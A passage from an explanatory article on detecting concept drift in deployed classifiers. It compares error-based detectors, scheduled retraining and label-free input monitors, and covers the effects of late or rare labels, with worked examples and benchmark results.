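At 100 reviews a day, every detector takes at least a month to react to the slow rise, and by then the error rate is between 13% and 16.5%. EDDM is the fastest of the three after a short stable period and the slowest after a long one. However, its early estimates are noisy. It usually waits for 30 errors before it starts testing, but the average of 30 distances between errors still has a standard error of about 1.7 cases, so chance alone can easily move the average by more than a tenth.

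The slow rise also removes ADWIN's large advantage over DDM after a long stable period. The benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues is consistent with this. For all four kinds of drift they tested, ADWIN's average rank among the detectors was worse when the drift was gradual than when it was sudden, while DDM's was better. Ranks are only relative, though, and most detectors did worse on gradual drift in absolute terms, even though Cerqueira and colleagues gave them more time by accepting an alarm at any point during the transition.

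RDDM, the variant of DDM that periodically drops old cases, also raises an alarm whenever a warning has lasted for a set number of cases, which suits slow change (Barros, Santos and Barddal, 2022, *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift*). In the slow rise after 10,000 stable cases, DDM would give its warning after about 2,900 cases and then stay at the warning level for roughly another 1,350, a wait that RDDM can shorten. RDDM's developers report that accuracy improves especially on gradual drift, with slightly more false alarms.

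### When an old pattern returns

*Characterizing Concept Drift* gives the example of someone who uses a phone app one way at home and another way at work. Each pattern recurs when the person returns to that place. DDM and ADWIN keep no record of earlier concepts, so they treat each recurrence as a new change. If the system discards its model after every alarm, it has to relearn the home pattern every evening and needs as many examples as it did the first time.

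*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes an early solution. Its FLORA programs learn from a window of recent examples, and one of them, FLORA3, also saves descriptions of concepts that have been stable for a while. When a change seems likely, FLORA3 finds the saved description that best fits the examples in the window, adjusts it to those examples, and switches to it if it then fits better than the current one.

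Later systems mostly store whole models. *Recurrent Concept Drifts on Data Streams* (Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than two dozen methods. One application is a sensor that identifies mosquitoes by their wing beats, which get faster in warmer air. Warm and cool spells recur, so a model that worked in the last warm spell should work in the next, provided the system can select the right stored model.

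One way to choose a stored model is to compare data. The thesis *Multivariate non-parametric statistical tests to reuse classifiers in recurring concept drifting environments* presents RCD, which stores a sample of the training data alongside each model. After an alarm, a statistical test checks whether the new data could come from the same distribution as one of the samples. If so, RCD reuses the corresponding model. This suits the mosquito sensor, because the inputs reveal the temperature. But a test that used only inputs would be useless for the property reader, since the articles stay the same when the reader's interests change.

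The other way is to compare performance. The Concept Profiling Framework (CPF) checks how well the stored models predict recent labelled cases, but it is hard to decide how many cases to wait for. Suppose the right stored model would make errors on 10% of current cases and a wrong one on 15%. If their errors are independent, the wrong model makes fewer errors on a sample of 50 cases about 18% of the time. With 500 cases the chance is below 1%, but collecting them takes five days at 100 reviews a day. Gunasekara and colleagues report that CPF reacts more slowly than its competitors because its sample size is fixed. They also report that CPF works very well on artificial data with clear recurrences but doesn't outperform RCD on real data.

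Gama and Kosina (2014), in *Recurrent concepts in data streams classification*, use a second layer of learning to characterise the kinds of cases each stored model handles well. Other methods try to predict when the next change will come. One uses the average time between past changes, and how much that time varies, to make a detector more sensitive when a change is due. If the cycle follows the calendar, giving the model the month or hour as an input may be enough.

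A wrong match can do more harm than having no stored models. The restored model makes errors from the start, and if DDM restarts at the same time, it uses this high error rate as its new baseline, so the errors don't trigger another alarm. Further training can also make the stored model less accurate on the concept it used to fit. ECPF, a successor to CPF, reduces both risks by training a copy of the old model and a new model on the incoming data, then keeping whichever is more accurate.

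Old input patterns may also return after the correct labels for them have changed. Suppose the owners of the comment filter keep a model from the last election campaign. The next campaign will probably bring similar comments, so a comparison of inputs would select that model. If the owners have rewritten the handbook since then, its verdicts will follow the old version.

### The Window Dilemma

Detectors and stored models are both more complicated than retraining on a schedule, and Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that they often don't improve results enough to justify the added complexity. They begin with a problem they call the Window Dilemma. A detector compares samples from two periods, and the choice of periods affects what kind of change it finds.

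Their example is a stream of numbers drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation stays at 1 while its mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. To compare the beginning with the end, a detector has to split the window. If it splits in the middle, the older half has a mean of about 2.5 and the newer half about 7.5. Both halves have a standard deviation of about 1.8, because each mixes numbers from many curves. If it splits near the end, the newer part closely reflects the latest curve, but the older part mixes numbers from almost the whole rise.

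In this example, the gap between the two means is the same for every split. If the split is at time k, the older part has a mean of k/20 and the newer part has a mean of (k + 100)/20, so they always differ by 5, half of the true rise. Comparing the means therefore understates the change, and a single split point is misleading when the change has no single date. With a reasonable number of cases, a gap of 5 would trigger an alarm at almost any split. That alarm would be correct, so the example doesn't show that windows create drift where there is none.

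Gower-Winter and colleagues also call drift detection "ill-posed", mainly because on real streams nobody can usually verify that a given alarm was right. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank detectors, but less serious for an owner who can investigate. If a factory replaced a sensor in the week of the alarm, its maintenance records will probably show it.

### A test on eleven data streams

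To find out whether detectors are useful in practice, Gower-Winter and colleagues ran 22 prediction methods on 11 real or partly real data streams. The streams cover topics such as electricity prices, weather and insects, and range from 1,600 to 581,012 cases. The usual procedure was to predict the next case, receive its label at once and learn from it. All methods used default settings.

Many of the methods combined a simple model with a rule for resetting it. The model was either naive Bayes or a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. Some rules reset the model when DDM, ADWIN or one of two input monitors, D3 and IBDD, raised an alarm. For comparison, Gower-Winter and colleagues also reset each model on a fixed schedule, every 60 cases on most streams. The table shows each method's median rank over the 11 streams, where 1 is best.

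| When the model starts again | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 13 |
| On a fixed schedule | 12 | 13 |
| After an ADWIN alarm | 16 | 12 |
| After a DDM alarm | 14 | 9 |
| After an IBDD alarm | 10 | 11 |
| After a D3 alarm (better of two versions) | 9 | 9 |

With naive Bayes, scheduled resets did better than both error monitors but worse than the input monitors. With the Hoeffding tree, they did no better than never resetting. They did especially badly on two streams of insect recordings with six classes, where a reset every 60 cases leaves only about ten examples of each class. On the stream with slow changes, naive Bayes was right 39.2% of the time with scheduled resets, 46.5% with none and 52.6% with ADWIN. For these simple models, alarms were often more useful than a schedule with an untuned interval.

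The case against detectors comes mainly from random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. An adaptive random forest that uses detectors to replace individual trees had the best median rank, 2. But an online forest without detectors had a rank of 3, as did an ordinary random forest that the experimenters regularly retrained on all past cases. Retraining only on the latest batch gave a rank of 4, and training once, on the first 100 cases, gave a rank of 14. Regular updating therefore improved the ranking much more than detectors did.

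The online forests had the advantage of learning after every case, whereas the ordinary ones waited for 50 to 5,000 new cases before retraining, depending on the stream. When Gower-Winter and colleagues put the online forests on the same schedule, one or the other of the two retrained forests had the best accuracy on every stream. This is partly because there were two of them to choose from. The forest trained on the latest batch beat the adaptive forest on seven streams, and the one trained on all past cases beat it on eight.

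On eight of the 11 streams, keeping all past cases also worked better than keeping only the latest batch. That contradicts the common assumption that a model should forget old data after a change. One possible reason is recurring drift. When an old pattern returns, a forest trained on all past cases still has examples of it in its training data, so there is no need to match the pattern to a stored model.

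The results also fit an explanation in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) of why some learners need detectors more than others. A Hoeffding tree keeps growing, so a permanent change can leave it with branches that no longer apply. The usual remedy is to detect the change and regrow those branches. A learner that predicts from a limited buffer of recent cases recovers by itself as old cases drop out, so a detector can only speed up its recovery.

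### Misleading benchmarks

One of the 22 methods ignored the inputs and always predicted the previous label. It had the worst median rank, but it was the most accurate method, at 91.4%, on Forest Covertype, where the task is to identify the type of forest on a patch of land. Consecutive cases there tend to have the same label, as in the electricity data, a property called autocorrelation. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues found the same problem in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020). On a stream of poker hands, repeating the previous label was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 62.0% for naive Bayes with DDM.

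Autocorrelated labels can make drift alarms look useful even when the alarms are unrelated to drift. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, demonstrated this on the Australian electricity data with random alarms and a predictor that chose the most common label since the last alarm. With no alarms, the predictor always gave the same answer and was right 58% of the time. Accuracy rose steadily as alarms became more frequent, reaching 85% with an alarm after every case, when the predictor repeated the last label. If the labels had been independent, repeating the last one would have been right only 51% of the time.

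Žliobaitė also collected 17 published results on the same data, and 11 of them were worse than repeating the last label. In Žliobaitė's own tests, a model with EDDM was right 84.9% of the time and one with DDM 82.7%. EDDM might have scored higher only because it raised more alarms, so the result doesn't show that it detects drift better.

In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Bifet, one of ADWIN's inventors, pointed out that even a method that doesn't detect change can improve accuracy if each of its alarms replaces the model. Bifet therefore recommended not judging detectors by accuracy alone. A partial remedy is to compare the model with a baseline that repeats the last label, dividing the model's gain in accuracy over the baseline by the largest gain possible. Souza and colleagues report 81.2% accuracy for naive Bayes with DDM on the electricity data,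 but the baseline was right 85.3% of the time, so the model scores −0.28.

### When an alarm is still worth having

Cerqueira and colleagues object that accuracy after retraining "conflates detector quality with model adaptability". A perfect alarm may not help a model that learns slowly, and a false alarm may help one that benefits from fresh data. Higher or lower accuracy in the test on 11 streams therefore doesn't prove that a detector was right or wrong about drift. D3, for example, led to the best results among the detectors in that test, but in *What Changed?* it missed every concept change.

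If labels are plentiful, retraining takes little compute and accuracy is the only goal, regular retraining with a good model is a strong option, and a detector may add nothing. The electricity stream in the test met all three conditions. Retraining every 50 cases meant building a forest about 900 times, with a label for each of the 45,312 cases.

Suppose each retraining of a comment filter takes several days of engineering work and safety checks, and the filter's error rate jumps from 10% to 20% about once a year. With weekly retraining, the owners would retrain 52 times a year and wait an average of 3.5 days after a jump. The drift detector ADWIN would raise an alarm after about three days, so they could react as quickly with one retraining a year, plus one for each false alarm they failed to recognise. If the error rate instead rose slowly over 100 days, ADWIN would take about 46 days to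 raise an alarm, and monthly retraining would start to correct the filter sooner. A sensible arrangement might therefore combine occasional scheduled retraining for slow drift with a detector for sudden changes.

Even if the owners retrain on a schedule, they still have to choose a window of training data. If they retrain on 100,000 old comments and 700 new ones, the new ones will have little influence. If they use only the new ones, the filter loses most of what it has learned. The right choice depends on whether the old comments' labels are still correct, which is close to what a drift detector is used to find out.

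The cause of drift may also matter more than accuracy. If a chemical plant installs a badly calibrated sensor, regular retraining may fit the model to the wrong readings and restore its accuracy, while the people who rely on those readings for other purposes never learn about the fault. Retraining also can't correct labels that no longer express what the designers want. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that detection isn't pointless, but they want methods that show where and how the data changed, not just whether they changed.

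Regular retraining can make such explanations harder to find. A filter that is retrained every week keeps its recorded error rate low, so an error monitor has less to detect. The owners could also run an unretrained copy of the original filter on the same reviewed comments. The copy's rising error rate would show how much the relation between comments and verdicts had changed since release, even if the working filter's error rate stayed at 10%.

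## Monitoring without labels

Error monitors need labels, and labels can be expensive. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) considers a hate-speech classifier that handles 500 million tweets a day. Labelling just 0.5% of them, at a dollar for every 50 tweets, would take about 350 workers and cost $50,000 a day. Input monitors avoid this cost because they use only the inputs and the model's outputs. They also have more data. The comment filter's reviewers label 100 comments a day, but an input monitor can use all 10,000.

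Most input monitors compare a reference window of older cases with a window of recent ones. They differ in what they compare and in how large a difference triggers an alarm.

### Tests on one feature at a time

A feature is a measured property of an input, such as a comment's length. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes every possible length and works out what share of the comments in each window are no longer than that. The largest gap between the two shares is the test statistic, D. With n old cases and m new ones, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level when D exceeds about

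1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

The population stability index (PSI) divides the range of a feature into bins. If bin i holds a share p_i of the old cases and q_i of the new ones, then

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i)

A common industry rule is to raise an alarm when the index exceeds 0.2. The table shows both measures for two possible changes in comment length.

| Length in characters | Reference window | After a small shift | After a large shift |
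|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 48% | 30% |
| 50 to 200 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Over 200 | 20% | 22% | 40% |
| D | – | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| PSI | – | 0.003 | 0.24 |

For the large shift, the middle bin adds nothing, and the index is (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30/0.50) + (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.10 + 0.14 = 0.24, which is enough for an alarm. The KS test also raises an alarm, even with only 100 comments in each window, because its threshold at that sample size is 0.19.

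With 10,000 comments in each window, the KS threshold falls to 0.019, so the small shift also triggers an alarm, even though its PSI is about a seventieth of the usual alarm level. A significant result means that a difference is probably real, but it may still be tiny. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant and none of the results mattered in practice.

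The PSI has the opposite weakness, since its usual threshold does not change with sample size. With ten bins and a large reference window, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size. For a batch of 50 cases, that average is 0.18, which helps explain the constant false alarms in Singh's simulation.

Testing many features also raises the chance of a false alarm. A monitor that tests 30 independent features at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm each time it runs. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes each test less sensitive.

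Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features combine. Suppose half of all comments are short and half come from new accounts. At first the new accounts write all the short comments, and later they write all the long ones. Neither feature's distribution has changed, so no test on a single feature can detect the change.

### Comparing whole distributions

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It starts from a measure of similarity between two cases a and b, usually

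k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them. The similarity is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. If x and x′ are different old cases, and y and y′ different new ones, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both windows come from the same distribution, an old case resembles a new one, on average, as much as it resembles another old one, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. To set the alarm threshold, a permutation test pools the old and new cases, splits them at random and recalculates the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. The monitor raises an alarm if the original MMD is larger than, say, 95% of the recalculated values.

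MMD can detect the swap between new and old accounts, but it is slow because it compares pairs of comments, and two windows of 10,000 comments contain about 200 million pairs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by splitting the data into batches. The method measures the distance from each reference batch and each new batch to a batch of training data, then uses a t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ. Splitting 5,000 cases into 50 batches of 100 cuts the number of comparisons about fiftyfold, and the t-test makes the shuffling unnecessary.

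D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector, trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. It labels every old case 0 and every new case 1, trains the classifier on some of them, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier does no better than chance and scores about 0.5. If it scores above a chosen threshold, such as 0.7, D3 raises an alarm.

The drift D3 can detect depends on its classifier. Its developers proposed a linear one, which would miss the swap between accounts because no weighted sum of the two features separates old cases from new. *What Changed?* warns against including features that always increase with time, such as a running case number, because they would let the classifier separate any two windows, even in a stable stream.

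### Signals from the model

All these methods treat every feature alike, whether or not the model relies on it. Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate the problem with two classifiers trained on different views of the same data. The same shift in the inputs makes one classifier useless without harming the other, but a monitor that ignores the model gives the same reading for both.

One remedy is to monitor the model's outputs. Žliobaitė proposed applying tests such as the KS test to a model's predictions or predicted probabilities, as *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) describes. If the comment filter normally flags 3% of 10,000 comments a day, the share flagged each day has a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points, assuming flags are independent. A rise to 4% would therefore be obvious within a day.

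Sethi and Kantardzic's own method, MD3, monitors confidence by tracking how many cases fall within the margin, the region near the boundary between classes where the model is least certain. A change far from the boundary doesn't trigger an alarm, because it probably doesn't affect any predictions. In their tests, MD3 raised far fewer false alarms than monitors of the features and performed about as well as a detector with all the labels. But a model can be confidently wrong. If users invent a new insult that looks like a harmless word, the filter may let it through with high confidence, and the number of uncertain cases won't change.

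STUDD uses a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed model, the teacher. The teacher learns from labelled data, and the student learns from the same inputs with the teacher's predictions in place of the labels. After deployment, both models predict every case, and an error monitor such as the Page–Hinkley test treats each disagreement as an error. The student learned to imitate the teacher only on the kinds of input in the training data, so the two are likely to disagree more often on new kinds.

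Other methods compare the predictions of models trained separately on the original task. They detect a change only if it affects the models differently. Two models that learned the same rule will continue to agree after that rule becomes outdated.

### Why no input monitor can detect pure real drift

Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that a change in P(Y|X) may disturb the agreement between student and teacher, but this can happen only if the inputs also change. The same limit provably applies to every method described so far.

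Let f be a fixed model, so that each input x determines an output f(x). A monitor takes the inputs X₁, …, X_n and their outputs, calculates some number T, and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold c. Since the inputs determine the outputs, T is a function of the inputs alone:

T = g(X₁, …, X_n)

The probability of an alarm therefore depends only on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose that cases are independent and that P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. The inputs then have the same joint distribution as before, so T does too:

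P(T > c after the change) = P(T > c before the change)

The left side is the monitor's power, and the right side is its false alarm rate. A monitor with a 5% daily false alarm rate will still raise an alarm by coincidence on 5% of days after the change.

More data doesn't help, because the equation holds for every n. Neither do confidence scores, a student or a hundred other fixed models, since all of these are functions of the inputs as well. The result no longer applies if the model keeps learning from new labels, because its outputs then carry information about them. It also doesn't apply if the change leads people to behave differently, for example if users write different comments once the filter's verdicts start to annoy them. In that case P(X) has changed. (Monitors that read labels have a similar limit when the recorded labels don't change either.)

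Monitoring only a model's inputs and outputs can miss a complete reversal of the labels, as in the SINE1 data. The inputs are points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and those below the curve y = sin x start out positive. When the labels swap, a fixed model that had learned the curve perfectly would start getting every point wrong. DDM would quickly detect the errors, but the inputs would still be spread evenly, and the model would still call 46% of them positive with the same confidence as before.

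The two kinds of drift can combine in four ways:

| P(X) | P(Y\|X) | What an input monitor can detect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Nothing, correctly | Stable stream |
| Changes | Same | The change in inputs | Snow in pictures of cars |
| Same | Changes | Nothing | SINE1, or the property reader |
| Changes | Changes | Only the change in inputs | New kinds of comment and a new handbook |

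An input monitor therefore can't distinguish the third situation from the first. It also can't distinguish the fourth from the second if the inputs change in the same way in both.

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018. A simple model learned to predict defaults from the 2008 loans, and four monitors compared each later year with 2008. They tracked the population stability index (PSI) of the features, the PSI of the model's scores, the uncertainty of its predictions and the distribution of its confidence. To simulate pure real drift, Solozobov flipped the recorded outcome of 3% of the loans in 2009 and gradually increased the share to 25% from 2013 onwards. The flipped outcomes did not change any of the four measurements in any year.

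In another simulation, Solozobov added noise to three features, first with the original outcomes and then with up to 20% of them flipped. The monitors gave identical readings in both cases. This was certain in advance because the monitors do not use the outcomes, so Solozobov presents the result as a check on the software. It is still a useful warning to lenders, who may wait years to learn whether a loan will default. Solozobov recommends that organisations also use other methods, such as regular audits with labels.

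### Alarms for harmless changes

Input monitors also raise alarms when the inputs change but the model still works. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021) gives the example of a clothing brand that replaces its lead designer. The brand's style changes, but a customer in the tropics still wants light clothes.

In Solozobov's unaltered loan data, the PSI of the features was above 0.5 every year from 2009, twice the study's alarm threshold of 0.25. From 2012 onwards, all four monitors were above their thresholds every year. These weren't false alarms in the statistical sense, because borrowers and lending standards had changed, but they didn't show whether the model's predictions had got worse. With the alarms already on, further changes were also hard to detect from them. When Solozobov added noise to the features, the combined alarm score changed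 in only one of the ten years.

Lenders could compare each year with the previous one instead of with 2008. That would probably trigger fewer alarms, but it could hide a slow change that adds up over a decade.

### Tests on real data streams

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) identifies 61 publications on drift detection without labels. Only ten contained a suitable detector and described it in enough detail to program it reliably. The paper tests seven of these detectors on 11 real data streams.

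Only one stream had both known dates of change and stable periods between them. It consists of 52,848 recordings of insects in a trap, where the temperature changes abruptly five times. The insects' wing beats change with the temperature, which creates drift for the detectors to find. The table gives results for five of the detectors, each with the settings that gave it the highest combined score.

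| Detector | Changes missed, out of 5 | Average delay (cases) | Cases between false alarms | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 3 | 92 | 20,664 | 104.6 |
| BNDM | 0 | 146 | 4,927 | 33.7 |
| SPLL | 1 | 133 | 5,185 | 31.2 |
| CSDDM | 0 | 220 | 2,328 | 10.6 |
| IBDD | 2 | 211 | 2,451 | 7.0 |

The combined score is the number of cases between false alarms, divided by the delay and multiplied by the share of changes detected. D3 scores highest by a wide margin despite missing three of the five changes, because its false alarms are so rare. BNDM, which tests each feature separately and detected all five, would suit an owner better if missing a change would be serious. The formula needs at least two false alarms to give a result, so BNDM and SPLL received no score on two artificial streams with 30 changes each, even though they detected every change.

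These results are probably better than an owner could expect in practice, since Lukats and colleagues chose the settings using the known dates of the changes. Poor settings could make a detector useless. UDetect, another of the seven, raised no alarms in 45% of its runs, and OCDD raised alarms at regular intervals in 38% of its runs, regardless of the data.

Lukats and colleagues had to build their own artificial streams because most of the streams in the standard software libraries change only the labels, and no input monitor could detect that drift.

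Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 streams. Each method began with a random forest trained on the first 500 or 1,000 cases, and every alarm led to retraining on the same number of recent cases, whose labels the owner would have to buy. The table shows the average ranks of seven of the ten methods by prediction quality and by how few labels they used for training, where 1 is best.

| When the model is retrained | Predictions | Labels used |
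|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.82 | 2.13 |
| When the student disagrees more (STUDD) | 6.97 | 3.50 |
| When outputs differ from the previous window | 6.58 | 4.34 |
| When outputs differ from a fixed window | 5.79 | 4.76 |
| When any feature differs (KS test) | 4.50 | 8.58 |
| When errors rise (all labels available) | 4.34 | 6.24 |
| On a fixed schedule | 4.16 | 9.24 |

The feature test seems almost as good as an error monitor, but it achieved this by raising alarms nearly all the time. On 13 of the 19 streams it used labels for more than 90% of the cases, so it was little different from retraining on a schedule. STUDD used far fewer labels, and on some streams it lost nothing by doing so. On insect data with abrupt changes it scored 0.79 on a measure of agreement with the true labels, the same as the error monitor, compared with 0.56 for a model without retraining. (The label counts favour the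 error monitor, because they leave out the labels it needs to measure errors in the first place.)

STUDD failed on bicycle-rental records, where the task was to predict whether demand would be high or low. It never raised an alarm and scored 0.02, barely better than chance, compared with 0.31 for the error monitor and 0.33 for scheduled retraining. The two output monitors also raised no alarms. The feature test detected changes and scored 0.33, so the inputs must have changed in ways that hardly affected the model's outputs. Monitoring the model instead of the features reduces unnecessary alarms, but it can miss harmful changes that a feature test would detect.

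### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

Some newer methods try to raise alarms only for changes that make predictions worse. Solozobov describes one that Amoukou and colleagues presented in 2024, which uses labelled data to train a second model to estimate where the first will make mistakes, then monitors the estimated errors. For example, if a car detector often fails on dark pictures, a run of dark pictures raises the estimate. The method needs no new labels, but it assumes that the link between inputs and mistakes stays the same. Pure real drift changes that link without changing the inputs, so the estimate stays the same even if the first model makes more mistakes.

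*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a monitor that uses labels with one that doesn't. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. If the hospital begins to treat more young adults, the model should still predict well, because it was trained on many of them and their risk is easy to predict. WATCH should not raise an alarm in this case. It should raise one if the patients are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe is especially dangerous to children, because the model may then fail.

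The main monitor gives every labelled case a strangeness score, such as the difference between the prediction and the true value. It then calculates a p-value, roughly the share of scores that are at least as high as the newest one. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To test this, the monitor places imaginary bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, when it bets on low p-values, multiplies the stake by

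1 − (p − 0.5)

after each case. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the stake by 1.48, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. (The monitor can also bet on high p-values or not bet.) If p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1 and no betting strategy can expect to gain. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 to at most 1%. If the drift is strong enough to produce a p-value of 0.02 every time, twelve cases are enough. The limit covers the whole stream, whereas ADWIN's covers only one step at a time.

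Without a further adjustment, this monitor would also react to harmless changes in the inputs, so WATCH gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. If young adults made up 20% of the old patients and 40% of the new ones, each old case involving a young adult counts double. WATCH estimates these weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, much as D3 does. A separate monitor that uses only the inputs determines when the reweighting starts.

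The two monitors together suggest a diagnosis. If only the input monitor reacts, the shift is probably harmless. If both react, WATCH's diagnosis is that the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work. If only the main monitor reacts, its diagnosis is real drift. These diagnoses can be wrong when two changes coincide. For example, if a hospital's patients become slightly younger just as a new microbe arrives, both monitors may react, and WATCH would attribute this to the change in patients.

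In tests on medical spending data, WATCH's reweighted monitor avoided the alarms that an unweighted version raised after a harmless shift. When the relation between inputs and spending changed, WATCH detected the change after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's predicted range. The unweighted version needed 115, so reweighting reduced alarms about harmless shifts but did not speed up detection.

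WATCH's main monitor needs the true label of every case it scores, so it doesn't overcome the limit on input monitors. Its guarantee against false alarms depends on several assumptions. The estimated weights must be right, so an alarm could mean only that they are wrong. The old data must include cases like the new ones, since reweighting can't make up for patients of an age that the hospital has never treated. Each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Early versions of the paper left out this last condition, which Prinster and colleagues added after finding a counterexample with three observations. It holds automatically in the setting they tested, where cases are independent.

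Estimating the weights may be the hardest part in practice. *What Changed?* tested its own version of WATCH, which detected the change in STAGGER quickly, within 34 to 51 cases, but missed three of five changes in SEA. On two of five streams without drift, it raised false alarms at every threshold tried, up to 10,000. If the weights were correct, Ville's inequality would make a betting stake that large very unlikely. *What Changed?* used a related statistic that restarts after losses and so raises more false alarms over a long stream, but the paper also attributes the instability to the weights.

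## Labels that arrive late, rarely or only for some cases

DDM, ADWIN and the main monitor in WATCH all need labels, and the calculations so far have mostly assumed that each label arrives immediately after the prediction. In practice, a cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment, a website's reviewers can read only a fraction of its comments, and a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An error monitor takes longer to detect a change when labels are late or rare, and it may never detect the change if the model's own decisions determine which cases get labels.

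### Late labels

If every label arrives 1,000 cases late, an error monitor receives the same sequence of errors 1,000 cases later, so its alarm is delayed by 1,000 cases. *What Changed?* measured this delay with its own monitor, which compares the inputs and labels of recent cases with those of older ones. The monitor detected real drift after 1,300 cases with prompt labels, 2,300 with labels 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 with labels 2,000 cases late. Late labels caused no false alarms and didn't affect the detection of changes in the inputs, which needs no labels.

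The length of the delay depends on the field. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical delays of days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for medical predictions. Monitors that need no labels can only partly make up for the delay. They missed pure real drift in Solozobov's simulations on fraud data, as in the earlier ones on loans.

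The length of the delay is partly a choice. A bank learns of a fraudulent payment when the customer complains, but nothing confirms a genuine one, so the bank has to decide how long to wait for a complaint before labelling a payment genuine. Solozobov reports that waits of 120 days or more are common in payment systems. A bank that waited only 30 days would get its error rate three months sooner, but it would record any fraud reported after that as a genuine payment.

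Delays that differ between outcomes can also cause false alarms. On a three-year loan, a borrower can default within months, but full repayment takes three years, so the first labels for new loans are all defaults. If the lender's business grows, a monitor that uses labels as they arrive will receive more and more early defaults, and it may raise an alarm even though borrowers are no more likely to default than before. The lender can avoid this by comparing loans at the same age, for example by tracking the share that default in their first year.

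After an alarm, the owners still have to replace the model. At the bank BGL BNP Paribas, labels typically arrive after 10 days, and a new model takes another 28 days to pass its checks and go into use. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, tested retraining methods on about a million of the bank's transactions with these delays included. Leaving them out overstated the benefit of retraining by up to 40% and changed which detectors looked best. Still, one detector, a version of HDDM, led to better predictions with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136.

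On the Australian electricity data, no retraining method beat the original model under the same delays. Frequent updates help on these data mainly because of autocorrelation, but by the time a new model went into use, its latest labels would be more than a month old.

### Rare labels

If labels are missing at random, the measured error rate is still right on average, but it is less precise. The comment filter's reviewers, for example, label only 1% of comments. ADWIN needed 285 labels to detect the earlier jump from 10% to 20%. Collecting that many would take about 40 minutes if the reviewers labelled every comment, but at 1% it takes almost three days, during which the filter handles 28,500 comments.

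The effects of late and rare labels add up. If a detector needs k labels, a share q of cases gets one, and labels arrive L cases late, then

detection delay ≈ L + k / q

If the filter's reviewers took five days to return each verdict, the alarm would come after about eight days instead of three.

Rare labels also reduce power when a stream changes repeatedly, because the detector may not collect enough labels before the next change. Suppose a stream changes every 20,000 cases and 1% of cases have labels. With the resulting 200 labels on each side of a change, ADWIN can typically detect a rise in the error rate from 10% only if the new rate is at least 33%. If all 20,000 cases on each side had labels, it could typically detect a rise to about 11.4%.

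### A test with late and missing labels

In *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detector set-ups in almost exactly this situation. They used seven artificial streams of 100,000 cases, each with changes at 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 cases. In one experiment they removed 99% of the labels at random, and in another they delivered all the labels 10,000 cases late. They ran each test 30 times and reset the model after every alarm. The table shows the median number of changes found, out of four, when the changes were sudden.

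| Stream | ADWIN, 99% missing | DDM, 99% missing | ADWIN, 10,000 late | DDM, 10,000 late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Agrawal 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| LED | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| MIXED | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Random RBF | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SINE | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Waveform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 99% of the labels missing, ADWIN found all four changes on two streams and none on three. The MIXED and SINE streams were probably the easiest because their concepts can reverse the labels. When labels arrived 10,000 cases late, ADWIN found every change on five streams. On MIXED and SINE, its average detection delay was 10,032 cases, 32 more than the label delay.

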